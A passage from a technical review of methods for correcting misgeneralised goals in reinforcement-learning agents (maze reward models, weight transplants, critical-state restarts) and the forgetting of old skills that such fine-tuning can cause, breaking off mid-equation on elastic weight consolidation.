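GPT-4 Turbo's judgments were noisy. Given 100 mazes with a marked path, which led to the cheese in half of them, it judged 77 correctly. It solved only 5 of 50 mazes itself, all needing three moves or fewer, which El Barj and Sautory take as a sign that a supervisor can be useful without being able to do the task. The reward model filtered out some of the noise. On held-out pairs, its clear preferences agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's at least 95% of the time, but it recovered only about half of GPT-4 Turbo's clear preferences. These figures may be slightly too high, because most of the held-out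 pairs included a rollout that was also used in fitting.

### Results by size of the cheese region

With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected agent did better than the comparison agent on mazes with the cheese anywhere when the training region had size 2 to 7 or 9, with the largest gain at size 4. The two agents did about equally well at sizes 1, 8 and 10. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the corrected agent did no better than the comparison agent at sizes below 4. The corrected agent still earned the maximum return of 10 on its training levels at every size.

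The failure at size 1 is to be expected. When the cheese is always in the corner, every level is what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call non-distinguishing, so rewarding moves towards the cheese cannot teach the agent whether to pursue the cheese or the corner.

In a larger region, the mouse sometimes heads for the corner when the cheese is a few squares away. The game's own reward barely penalises this, since ten wasted steps lower the reward by about 0.1 out of 10. If a reward model subtracted a hypothetical 0.1 for each step away from the cheese, the same ten steps would lower the reward by about 1. El Barj and Sautory attribute their gains to this kind of penalty for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. In the largest regions, the comparison agent learned to find the cheese without help, which left less to correct.

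They did not test this explanation. Unlike the game's reward, the learned reward also arrives at every move, and that alone might change how the agent explores. Training an agent with a reward model fitted to randomly shuffled preferences would show how much of the gain came from GPT-4 Turbo's judgements.

The paper also does not report the number of random seeds. It describes two agents, one for each kind of reward, which suggests that each was trained only once at each region size. This makes small differences hard to interpret. The method helped at sizes 7 and 9 but not at 8, a pattern with no obvious explanation except chance.

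### What the training score could hide

El Barj and Sautory use "capability" to mean the return on the training levels, which they average over the last 1.5 million steps. This measure fills only the upper left cell of the two-by-two table from the first section. If the correction had damaged performance only on held-out original levels, their figures would not have shown it.

In this case a large difference between the two seems unlikely. Cobbe and colleagues found that 10,000 levels may be needed to close the gap between training and test scores in Procgen. This agent trained on 100,000, so memorised routes would have been of little use to it.

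The ceiling on the score is a bigger problem. A mouse earns 10 for reaching the cheese however long it takes, so a corrected mouse that took twice as many steps would still score 10 if it arrived before time ran out. A tester could detect this by counting the steps to the cheese on held-out original levels before and after the correction.

The design gives reasons to expect little forgetting. The agent kept playing mazes like those it had always played, so its state coverage changed little, and it still needed to find its way to the upper right. But with $\lambda = 1$, its old skills were protected only if the reward model rewarded them. The researchers cut all the rollouts to at most 50 steps before fitting the model, and the agent had reached the cheese within that limit in only 46% of them. The reward model's training data therefore included no examples of how a longer route ends. The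 agents' perfect training returns suggest that this did no serious harm in Maze, but it might in a game with longer levels.

### Changed rewards and changed levels

A simpler correction would have been to continue training the agent, with the game's own reward, on mazes where the cheese can be anywhere. El Barj and Sautory call this the straightforward solution but do not test it. They assume that the true reward on the new levels is unavailable, or that the training levels cannot be changed. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether their method is nearly as good as changing the levels or far worse.

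The assumption is artificial in Maze, since the game can compute rewards in the varied mazes where the 158 rollouts were recorded. It may be realistic elsewhere. For example, an engineer can often put a robot in an unfamiliar situation and watch it without having a program that scores the result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead assume that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward there is reliable, though they acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in such unusual cases.

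Moving the goal gives the agent strong evidence about what to pursue, but it may reduce practice at old skills. Changing only the reward preserves that practice, but the agent can then learn about the goal only from differences in the old levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence on what can go wrong when the old and new goals overlap.

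The researchers trained PPO agents to find one object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. After 3 million steps, they trained copies of each agent for another 3 million with a different object as the goal. This produced 12 agents trained on one goal and 96 trained on two in succession. They then placed every possible pair of 24 objects in mazes and counted how often each agent reached each object first over 100 episodes.

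The original goals persisted after the new training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training also hindered learning of the new goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

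Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Let $\phi$ be a list of zeros and ones marking the features of the current goal, and $w$ the value of each feature. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training changes $w_0$ to

$$w = w_0 + \frac{v^* - \phi \cdot w_0}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

so it raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a fixed target $v^*$. With a target of 2 and all values starting at zero, this gives:

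| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After the first stage, the red cross has a value of 1 because it is red. The second stage adds only 1 more, split between red and cross, and doesn't lower the value of diamonds. The red diamond, the old goal, ends up with a value of 2.5 and the red cross, the new goal, with 2, so an agent that fitted this simplified version would still tend to choose the red diamond if it saw both.

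In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one can affect the value of another. Across a wider set of 298 agents, the model correctly predicted, in about 88% of clear-cut comparisons, which object an agent reached more often. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, although the large number of similar combinations partly makes up for this. They tested preferences but did not separately check whether the second stage had damaged the agents' ability to navigate.

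In Maze, the corner may act like the shared colour. If the cheese is still near the corner during the correction, going to the corner brings the agent close to its reward, and the correction may strengthen the old habit. When the cheese is far away, the empty corner is more like a distractor, an object that earns nothing. In Brown and Young's model, training with a distractor also lowers the value of the distractor's features. Nobody has tested this analogy between objects and places, but if it holds, moving the cheese well away from the corner would work better than changing the reward alone.

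### Copying a few weights into a Craftax agent

Further training can change every weight in a network. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of preliminary research, describes an attempt to find a narrower way to change an agent's goal. The agent earned rewards for completing a series of achievements in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which a player survives, fights monsters, gathers resources and crafts tools. Its network was a transformer with about 5 million weights that took in a buffer of past observations and was trained with PPO for 1 billion steps.

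The researcher first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations, the numbers its network computes at each step. A linear probe predicts a fact from the activations $h$ using a weighted sum, $p \cdot h$. If a probe can predict the agent's next target, then adding a multiple of $p$ to $h$, a technique called steering, might replace that target with another. The probes predicted the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with.

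Probes on the agent's activations were highly accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation. An agent that has wood and stands beside a crafting table will probably craft something, and a probe can predict this without any information about the agent's goals. Steering with the probe directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The researcher then fine-tuned copies of the agent, each with one of twelve new reward schemes, for 50 million steps, 5% as many as in the original training. Some copies earned rewards only for killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons, and others for making torches or arrows, gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, or placing stone on water or lava. A heavy penalty on the absolute change in each weight kept most of the network close to the original.

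Finally, the researcher transplanted into the original agent only the weights that had changed most in each copy. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the fully fine-tuned one on the new reward, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

When the researcher repeated the fine-tuning with the same reward and five different environment seeds, many of the same weights changed most each time. Five random selections of 25,000 weights out of 5 million would almost certainly have no weight in common, so the overlap is not a coincidence. But it does not show that the weights encode a goal. Some weights may change a lot in any further training, and the most-changed weights for different rewards also overlapped noticeably. The overlap was large for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which require similar skills.

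The study measured only the return on the new reward. It reports no scores on the ordinary Craftax achievements after a transplant, so an agent made to hunt cows may have become worse at something else.

To place stone on lava, the agent must first obtain a wooden pickaxe, mine stone and find lava, all while staying alive. The agent with the transplant matched the fine-tuned agent on this task, which is some evidence that the transplant left these skills largely usable.

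In a more direct test, the researcher transplanted the weights for two goals at once, averaging any that appeared in both sets, and the agent mostly kept its improvement on each goal. If the weights for hunting cows had ruined the agent's ability to gather iron, the combined transplant should have scored much worse on iron than the iron weights alone. Leaving the iron weights out would be a stronger test, since they might repair some of the damage that the cow weights cause. The researcher could easily run it with the twelve reward schemes, by giving the agent one transplant and scoring it on the other eleven rewards.

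Each of these goals was something the agent already did or something that helped it in the ordinary game. The write-up concludes that fine-tuning probably strengthened existing reflexes and that the network had no general store of goals to redirect. The same kind of correction might therefore work for an agent that already recognises the right object but gives it too little weight. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the CoinRun agent does not represent the coin at all, fine-tuning would have no such reflex to strengthen.

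### How much else a small edit changes

Later work has redirected agents without changing their weights. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, studied an agent in Heist, a Procgen game in which the player must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open the locks on the way to a gem. The researchers tested the agent in a maze with no locks and an object in each of its four arms. The unmodified agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time, so it could still navigate the maze.

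Other targets were harder to select. Subtracting 5.8 in the same layer made the agent take the red key first in only 52% of trials. Adding 0.30 in an earlier layer raised this to 75%, and the researchers had difficulty predicting which value would produce which target. At extreme values, the agent more often collected nothing.

Removing such an edit restores the original agent exactly, an advantage over fine-tuning if the correction goes wrong. But the results come from a simple maze without locks, mostly with a single saved version of the agent. In an ordinary Heist level, the agent has to get the blue key first, so an edit that successfully made it always head for the green one would probably leave it stuck.

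The number of edited weights is also a poor guide to the risk. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* examined an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses memory to act in it. Subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of the original weights retained full performance on the task. Edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. If so few weights are enough to perform the task, a badly chosen edit of the same size could presumably ruin the agent's performance.

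*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports an extreme case of damage from a small weight change. Language models directly wrote the weights of small game-playing networks, and 300,000 steps of further training with PPO then reduced average held-out success from 0.50 to 0.01. By the first saved checkpoint, the weights had changed by only about $10^{-4}$ overall, and a random change of the same size to the same weights was just as destructive. Plain gradient descent with small steps left success higher, at 0.22 to 0.25.

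These networks were unusually fragile because nobody had trained them to tolerate small changes. When the researchers asked for more robust weights, two of the language models produced networks that withstood about 10,000 times the noise that halved the standard networks' success rate. Their own success rates were 3 and 8 percentage points lower as a result. A network trained with millions of PPO updates is probably much less fragile than the standard ones, since it had to keep working while its weights changed.

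Comparing against random noise would still be useful for an ordinary corrected agent. In Craftax, for example, a tester could change the 50,000 transplanted weights by the same amounts but in random directions, then score the agent on its usual achievements. If this did as much harm as the transplant, the new goal would not have caused the loss, and a smaller or more carefully placed change might avoid it.

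## Refining a stalled agent by restarting it from its critical moments

If a simulator can save and restore its state, an engineer can start an agent's training episodes just before a critical moment instead of at the beginning. The agent then gets more practice where it needs it, but it meets fewer of the other situations in the task. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested such restarts on agents whose training had stalled. Two of the eight agents got worse at the full task when restarted only from critical moments, but all eight improved when the researchers mixed these restarts with ordinary starts and rewarded exploration.

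They wanted to raise the agent's return, not to correct a particular fault. The narrow version still resembles corrective fine-tuning, because a trained agent practises on a small selection of situations and then has to perform the whole task.

### Finding the critical moments

RICE finds these moments with a modified version of *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method by the same lead authors. A second network, the mask network, receives the state at each step and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts as usual, and if it outputs 1, a random action replaces the agent's. The mask network is trained to output 1 as often as possible without changing the agent's return.

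In Pong, random paddle movements do no harm while the ball is flying away, but they lose the point when the ball is about to arrive. The mask network therefore learns to output 0 as the ball approaches. Its probability of outputting 0 at a given step serves as that step's importance.

The original StateMask minimises the absolute difference between the returns of the masked and unmasked agents. RICE instead maximises the masked agent's return plus a small bonus for each random action. This change cut training time by 16.8% on average. It relies on the assumption that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own. Under that assumption, masking cannot raise the return, so maximising the masked agent's return also minimises the difference.

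That assumption may fail where an agent's fault lies. When a CoinRun agent is about to run underneath a coin, a random action might be a jump that collects the coin. The mask network would then be rewarded for outputting 1, so the method would rate the moment as unimportant. In the StateMask experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that a version that maximised the return identified critical steps less accurately for poorly trained agents. The later RICE tests found the two methods about equally accurate, but none of the agents tested had a deliberately planted fault.

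### Mixing the restarts

Each round of training starts from a critical state with probability $p$, and otherwise from an ordinary starting state. To find the critical state, the program runs the pre-trained agent for an episode, scores every step with the mask network, and restores the most critical state. From either state, the agent plays on and PPO updates its policy. Cheng and colleagues set $p$ to 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the task.

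They also add an exploration bonus to the reward:

$$R' = R + \lambda \,\lVert f(s') - \hat f(s') \rVert^2.$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent has just reached, $f$ is a fixed network with random weights, and $\hat f$ is a network trained to predict the output of $f$. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent revisits them. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0.001 or 0.01. The bonus encourages the agent to try something new after a restart, since it might otherwise repeat the behaviour it had stalled on.

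The theoretical guarantee limits how far the refined policy $\pi'$ can fall short of the best policy $\pi^*$ when both begin from ordinary starting states $\rho$. One step of the proof gives

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho) - V^{\pi'}(\rho) \le \frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $d^*(s)$ is how often the best policy visits state $s$ and $\mu(s)$ is how often training starts there. The number $\epsilon$ limits how much the refined policy could still gain, on average, by improving a single action. If training never starts from some state that the best policy visits, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Restarting only from critical states usually has this problem, because it leaves out the ordinary starting states.

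The final theorem cannot explain why a mixture works better. Its proof replaces $\mu$ with only the critical-state part of the mixture, and the resulting bound is tightest when every restart is from a critical state.

The theorem also assumes that the pre-trained agent visits the states the best policy visits, and that a better policy covers those states more fully. Cheng and colleagues check the second assumption only in an example with two states. The limit is loose, since a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies $\epsilon$ by 10,000. It also does not guarantee that the refined agent will be at least as good as the original.

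Coverage also matters in practice. In Mountain Car, where a car must get out of a valley, the pre-trained agent rarely left the area around its starting point. Its critical states were therefore uninformative, and RICE became equivalent to using the exploration bonus alone.

### Critical restarts, mixed restarts and ordinary training

Four of the eight tasks involve simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and a robot arm reaching for a target. The other four are cryptocurrency mining, defending a computer network, driving across traffic, and altering malware so that a detector misses it. The table gives the average score after refinement, and higher is always better. "Ordinary training" means continuing PPO at a lower learning rate.

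| Task | Before | Ordinary training | Critical states only | Mixture with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,139 |
| Mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 17.03 |
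| Malware (% undetected) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 57.5 |

Restarting only from critical states did worse than ordinary training in five of the eight tasks. In network defence it lowered the agent's score by 3.3 points, a clear loss given standard deviations of 0.3 before and 0.8 after. The 2.7-point fall in driving is less certain, because the standard deviations there were about 2. In the earlier StateMask experiments, however, restarting only from critical steps raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points in four games, including Pong and Connect 4.

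The last column of the table combines two changes, the mixture and the exploration bonus. To see how much the mixture mattered, Cheng and colleagues kept the bonus and varied $p$, the share of rounds that began from a critical state rather than an ordinary one, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Scores were low at 0 and 1, and generally highest at 0.25 or 0.5.

Mixing restarts with ordinary training does not make up for choosing the restart states badly. When the program restarted the network-defence agent from randomly chosen states in its own episodes, the agent scored −25.94, again below its starting score, although the results varied widely (standard deviation 2.34). A poorly chosen set of corrective situations might do similar harm, even when mixed with ordinary training.

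### How much the narrow version overfits

A separate experiment on the malware task tested each stage of the method over 500 runs. It also tested the narrowly refined agent from both kinds of starting state.

| Training after the stall | Starting states in the test | Runs undetected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 33.8% |
| Ordinary training | Ordinary | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | Critical | 50.8% |
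| Critical states only | Ordinary | 36.2% |
| Mixture | Ordinary | 58.4% |
| Mixture with exploration | Ordinary | 68.2% |

Cheng and colleagues interpret the 14.6-point gap between the narrowly refined agent's scores on the two tests as overfitting. The gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is not chance. But some of it may have existed before the refinement, because a critical state may be an easier place to start. The original agent's score from critical states would show whether it did, but they do not report that score.

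When started from ordinary states, the narrowly refined agent did about as well as the original agent and the agent given more ordinary training. The differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. On this evidence, the improvement from narrow refinement did not carry over to the full task, but the refinement did not make the agent worse at it.

The agent's actions changed far more than its score. Before refinement, it added bytes to unused space in the file in 99.9% of its actions. After training only from critical states, it never did this from an ordinary start and instead changed the file's timestamp, which was of similar value, in 98.7% of its actions. After training on the mixture, it used both alterations, in 51% and 37% of its actions respectively. A corrected game agent could likewise lose an old skill but keep the same average return because it has improved at something else.

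A mistake in the reward also partly caused the stall. At each step, the program compared the detector's output with its output for the original file instead of its output for the file from the previous step. After this was corrected and the intermediate rewards were scaled up, a newly trained agent had a success rate of 72.0% without any refinement, compared with 42.2% under the old reward. A developer should therefore check the reward before looking for critical moments to restart the agent from.

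### Ordinary starts are not new levels

The main scores all come from ordinary starting states in the same task. They would show whether extra practice at one moment had damaged the rest of an episode, but not performance on unseen layouts. Some conditions vary between episodes, such as the position of the robot arm's target, but Cheng and colleagues describe no held-out set of roads, files or other layouts, and none of their tasks is a Procgen game.

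Ordinary starts may also do less to protect the agent's existing skills in CoinRun. Suppose an engineer restarts the agent just before it runs past a coin. Adding ordinary starts on the same relocated-goal levels would restore practice on hazards before the coin, but not on those beyond it, because taking the coin ends the episode. To protect the skills needed for those later hazards, the engineer would also have to include original levels in the mixture.

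### Later repairs that test performance elsewhere

More recent work on robots and driving often scores easy or ordinary cases separately. *ESCAPE* (2026) compares ways to continue training a robot policy after a collision. One returns the robot to its starting position, and another picks at random between that and going back to 15 or 20 steps before the collision. The second method had a higher success rate than the first in hard scenes (76.2% versus 67.9%) but a lower one in easy scenes (90.3% versus 92.7%). Its overall success rate was still higher (83.7% versus 81.0%), so the overall figure alone would not show the possible loss in easy scenes.

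*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also counts forgotten cases. Its method for refining a policy on hard cases caused 41% less forgetting than fully fine-tuning the policy with reinforcement learning. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier training, also limited general forgetting. However, it left the largest share of hard cases unsolved, at 39.6%, so a retention method can protect old behaviour partly by preventing the policy from learning to handle the hard cases.

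Training on repairs alone can be much more damaging than it was in the malware task. *RECALL* (2026) reports severe forgetting in robot policies fine-tuned only on demonstrations of how to recover from difficult situations. Adding the old data to these demonstrations preserved performance on the earlier tasks.

A drone policy provides better evidence on unseen layouts. In *AeroRSI*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) repaired a 2-billion-parameter model that flies a simulated drone to a described target. After each failed training flight, they restored states from various distances before the failure and tried several actions in each, some from the policy and others from simple rules such as climbing. The policy then flew on, and they accepted an action as a repair only if the flight went well twice. They trained the policy to imitate the repairs and, as a retention method, to keep its existing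 actions in states from successful flights.

Three rounds of repair raised success on all 3,005 test routes from 46.4% to 67.5% and halved collisions. On the 958 routes in environments the drone did not visit during the repair, success rose from 36.9% to 46.2%, so the repair caused no net loss on new layouts. However, this was imitation learning, and the original policy failed on most routes, which left relatively little performance to damage.

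Removing the retention method barely changed success after the first round (57.5% instead of 57.6%), but collisions rose from 29.5% to 32.0%. That rise is small, since two tests of the same policy can differ by about 2 points in success. Turns also rose from 15.8% to 19.6% of actions, closer to the 30% in the repairs, which suggests how a narrow set of repairs could affect normal flight. Forgetting may have been much milder than in *RECALL* because the repairs came from failures on a large set of training routes.

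The policy's failures also changed as it improved. A second round of training on the first round's repairs brought success to 60.3%, while a second round on newly collected repairs brought it to 66.0%. RICE trains its mask network only once, on the original agent, so the critical moments it identifies could become outdated during a long refinement.

Even the successful repair had side effects that the success rate did not show. The median peak flight height rose from 10 to 36 metres, because many repairs worked by climbing over obstacles. The share of flights that ran out of time also rose, from 1.2% to 6.8%. When Wu and colleagues capped the height at 15 metres above the start on 999 test routes, the policy kept 13.2 of its 16.2 points of improvement.

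## A robot arm and Montezuma's Revenge: skills lost before the agent needs them

The losses in the RICE experiments were mostly moderate. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found much larger losses in agents that had mastered the later part of a task but not the beginning. When fine-tuned on the whole task, these agents lost their later skills while still learning the beginning. A robot arm went from perfect success at one stage to complete failure within 100,000 steps, and ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch.

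The robot arm and Montezuma's Revenge agents were missing a skill, whereas an agent in need of correction has learned a wrong habit. Training to fix either problem can leave the agent without practice at things it already does well.

### CLOSE and FAR states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of the new task into two sets, CLOSE and FAR. CLOSE contains the states that the agent can easily reach from the start and visits often. FAR contains the states it can reach only by getting through CLOSE. In a video game, CLOSE might be the first level and FAR all the later ones.

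A state coverage gap exists when a pre-trained agent performs well mostly on states far from the start (FAR) and doesn't know how to behave on those near it (CLOSE). Early in fine-tuning, every episode ends in CLOSE, so all the new data comes from there. The updates interfere with the agent's behaviour on FAR, and no data from FAR corrects the damage. In one example, a simulated robot could already pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, but now had to open a drawer first. It forgot how to handle the object before it had learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to relearn the forgotten skill.

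### A two-state example

The same problem can arise in a task with only two states and one adjustable weight, $\theta$. In the starting state $s_0$, the agent moves to $s_1$ with probability $\theta$ and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it stays in $s_0$ and earns nothing. In $s_1$, it stays with probability $f$ and earns 1 each time, or falls back to $s_0$ and loses 1. The discount factor is 0.9, so staying in $s_1$ forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

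The single weight controls the behaviour in both states, because $f = 2\,|\theta - 0.5|$. Before fine-tuning, $\theta = 0$ and $f = 1$. The agent behaves perfectly if someone places it in $s_1$, but it never leaves $s_0$. Fine-tuning starts it in $s_0$ and adjusts $\theta$ in whichever direction increases the value of that state,

$$v_0 = \frac{10\,\theta\,(0.1 + 0.9f)}{1 - 0.9f + 0.9\theta}.$$

The last column of the table shows what this value would be if $f$ stayed at 1 whatever happened to $\theta$.

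| $\theta$ | $f$ | Value of $s_0$ | Value of $s_0$ with $f$ fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 | 5.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 9.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Fine-tuning stops at $\theta \approx 0.11$, where the value of $s_0$ is 2.22. The best policy, at $\theta = 1$, is worth 10, but any small step towards it lowers the value because the agent falls out of $s_1$ more often. The value of $s_1$ has dropped from 10 to 3.33. With $f$ fixed at 1, the value of $s_0$ would have kept rising to 10, so in this example losing the old skill also prevents the agent from fully learning the new one.

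### Why an update for one state changes another

In a real network, the connection between two states runs through many shared weights. Let $z(s)$ be one of the network's outputs in state $s$, such as its score for jumping, and let $\nabla z(s)$ be the gradient, which lists how strongly each weight affects that output. A small update that raises the output in $s$ changes the weights by $\eta \nabla z(s)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The output in another state $s'$ then changes by approximately

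$$\Delta z(s') \approx \eta\, \nabla z(s') \cdot \nabla z(s).$$

The change is therefore proportional to the overlap of the two gradients. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call this overlap "function interference". If it is zero, the update does not affect the other state. In the two-state example, the gradients are 1 for $\theta$ and −2 for $f$ (while $\theta$ is below 0.5), so every increase of 0.01 in $\theta$ lowers $f$ by 0.02.

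A small game called AppleRetrieval shows how the overlap depends on what the agent sees. The agent has to walk $M$ squares to the right to fetch an apple, then walk back to the left. Its observation $o$ is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. It computes a score $wo + b$ from two weights, $w$ and $b$, and a higher score makes it likelier to step right. The gradient of the score is $(o, 1)$, so the overlap between the two directions is

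$$(-c)(c) + 1 = 1 - c^2.$$

If $c = 0.5$, the outward state's overlap with the return state is 0.75, and its overlap with itself is 1.25. An update that raises the outward score by 1 therefore raises the return score by 0.6, which pushes the agent right when it should go left. At $c = 1$, the overlap between the two states is zero.

Wołczyk and colleagues first trained the agent on the return trip, then fine-tuned it on the whole trip. The agent forgot more when $c$ was smaller, as the formula predicts. It also forgot more when the apple was further away, because it was then less likely to reach the apple early in training and practise the return.

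The formula is accurate only for small steps, and many optimizers rescale the gradient before changing the weights. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends comparing the network's errors before and after an update, which avoids the approximation and takes less computation. During a correction, an engineer could similarly save images from the later parts of original levels and check how the agent's action probabilities on them change.

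The same effect occurs in the critic. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses the term churn for unintended changes in the outputs for states outside the current batch, and describes how churn in the value estimates adds to churn in the policy and vice versa.

Corrections also depend on overlap, so removing all of it would not be a solution. Training on one level with a relocated goal helps on an unseen one only if the updates also change the agent's behaviour there. The engineer wants the agent to learn to pursue the coin on other levels too, without changing how it handles saws.

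### Four stages with a robot arm

The robot-arm task, RoboticSequence, combines four tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated manipulation. In a single episode, the arm must hammer in a nail (hammer), push an object to a given place (push), pull out a bolt (peg-unplug-side) and push an object around a wall (push-wall). Each stage begins only when the arm has completed the previous one, and the starting and goal positions vary randomly.

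Wołczyk and colleagues first trained the arm on the last two stages until it succeeded every time. They then fine-tuned it on the whole sequence with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that learns from stored past experience as well as new data. They repeated each experiment with at least 20 random seeds.

Success on push-wall fell to 0 within 100,000 steps, even though the policy still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions in part of the state space. A single bad action can ruin an attempt, so slightly lower accuracy on each action can greatly reduce the success rate. For example, an agent that must take 50 correct actions in a row and gets each one right 95% of the time would succeed in only about 8% of attempts.

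By 500,000 steps, the policy gave low probabilities to the old actions along all the recorded trajectories. The arm later relearned push-wall, but these probabilities did not recover, which suggests that it had found a new solution instead of returning to the old one. On the full sequence, ordinary fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch. When the researchers added behavioural cloning, a retention method explained below, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes.

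The network had a separate output layer for each stage, so training on the hammer stage did not directly alter the output layer for push-wall. The damage must have come mainly through the layers the stages shared. The researchers compared the network's activations before and during fine-tuning and found that the later layers of the policy network had generally changed more than the early ones. The early layers changed quickly at first, then partly reverted once the arm was practising the old stages again.

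#### Larger networks and longer openings

Earlier studies of supervised learning had found that forgetting can start to disappear in larger networks. Wołczyk and colleagues tried nine network sizes, with two, three or four hidden layers of 256, 512 or 1,024 units each, and found no clear relation between size and forgetting. With three layers, performance on the old stages still fell to zero but recovered relatively quickly. With two or four layers, the earlier training gave no significant benefit.

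The largest of these networks had only about 3 million weights, so the experiment cannot rule out that size protects much larger networks. But size alone doesn't guarantee protection. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter language model, trained by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, also failed at some tasks that earlier saved versions had solved.

To vary the size of CLOSE, the researchers put between one and four unfamiliar stages before the two familiar ones. They measured the benefit of the earlier training as

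$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

where $A$ is the pre-trained arm's success rate on a familiar stage, averaged over the whole of fine-tuning, and $A_0$ is the same average for an arm trained from scratch. A score of 1 means perfect success throughout, and 0 means that the earlier training was no help.

With ordinary fine-tuning, a single unfamiliar stage removed most of the benefit, leaving scores of 0.28 on peg-unplug-side and 0.18 on push-wall. With four such stages, the scores were 0.03 and 0.00. The 90% confidence intervals are wide (0.01 to 0.46 for the score of 0.28), so it is less certain that scores fall as stages are added than that they are already low with one.

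The order of the stages mattered even more. When the familiar stages came first, the arm practised its old skills from the beginning and did not forget them. With the stages in that order, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods, or slightly better.

The researchers also tested how different CLOSE has to be from FAR for forgetting to occur. They repeated the same two stages twice in a row and, in the first pair, added a constant to every number the arm observed. Adding 0.01 caused no forgetting, adding 0.1 caused some, and adding 1 or 10 caused total forgetting. They take this as initial evidence that even small differences can cause forgetting. A larger shift probably also kept the arm away from the unshifted stages for longer, since its old policy would no longer have worked on the shifted ones. The experiment does not separate the effect of this longer absence from the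 effect of the shift itself.

### Room 7 in Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and enemies. Rewards are rare, so Wołczyk and colleagues used PPO with the same kind of exploration bonus as RICE. They trained an agent from Room 7 onward, then fine-tuned it on the whole game, starting in Room 1. Rooms 1 to 6 were therefore CLOSE, and the later rooms were FAR.

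During fine-tuning, the researchers regularly tested the agent in Room 7, whether or not it could reach the room on its own. The agent succeeded if it earned a coin, picked up a new item or left by a different passage from the one it had entered through. Its success rate fell considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps, the agent began to reach Room 7 on its own and its success rate there started to rise again, but not to its original level. A reduced ability to learn could have contributed to the incomplete recovery, alongside forgetting.

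The success rate in Room 7 stayed stable throughout with behavioural cloning or elastic weight consolidation, another retention method. The agent with behavioural cloning also earned a higher return over the whole game than the agent with ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage appeared at around 20 million steps, when it reached Room 7 and still had its old skills.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three other rooms as the starting point for pre-training. Ordinary fine-tuning again caused a sharp early drop in performance, and behavioural cloning reduced this drop in every room but Room 14.

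Even with ordinary fine-tuning, the agent kept some of what it had learned in pre-training. It left Room 1 quickly, although it had never seen that room in pre-training. Later, it visited a narrower range of rooms than the agent with behavioural cloning. Measuring only how quickly the agent left Room 1 would have missed the loss in Room 7.

### Three ways to keep the old skills

#### Elastic weight consolidation

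Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

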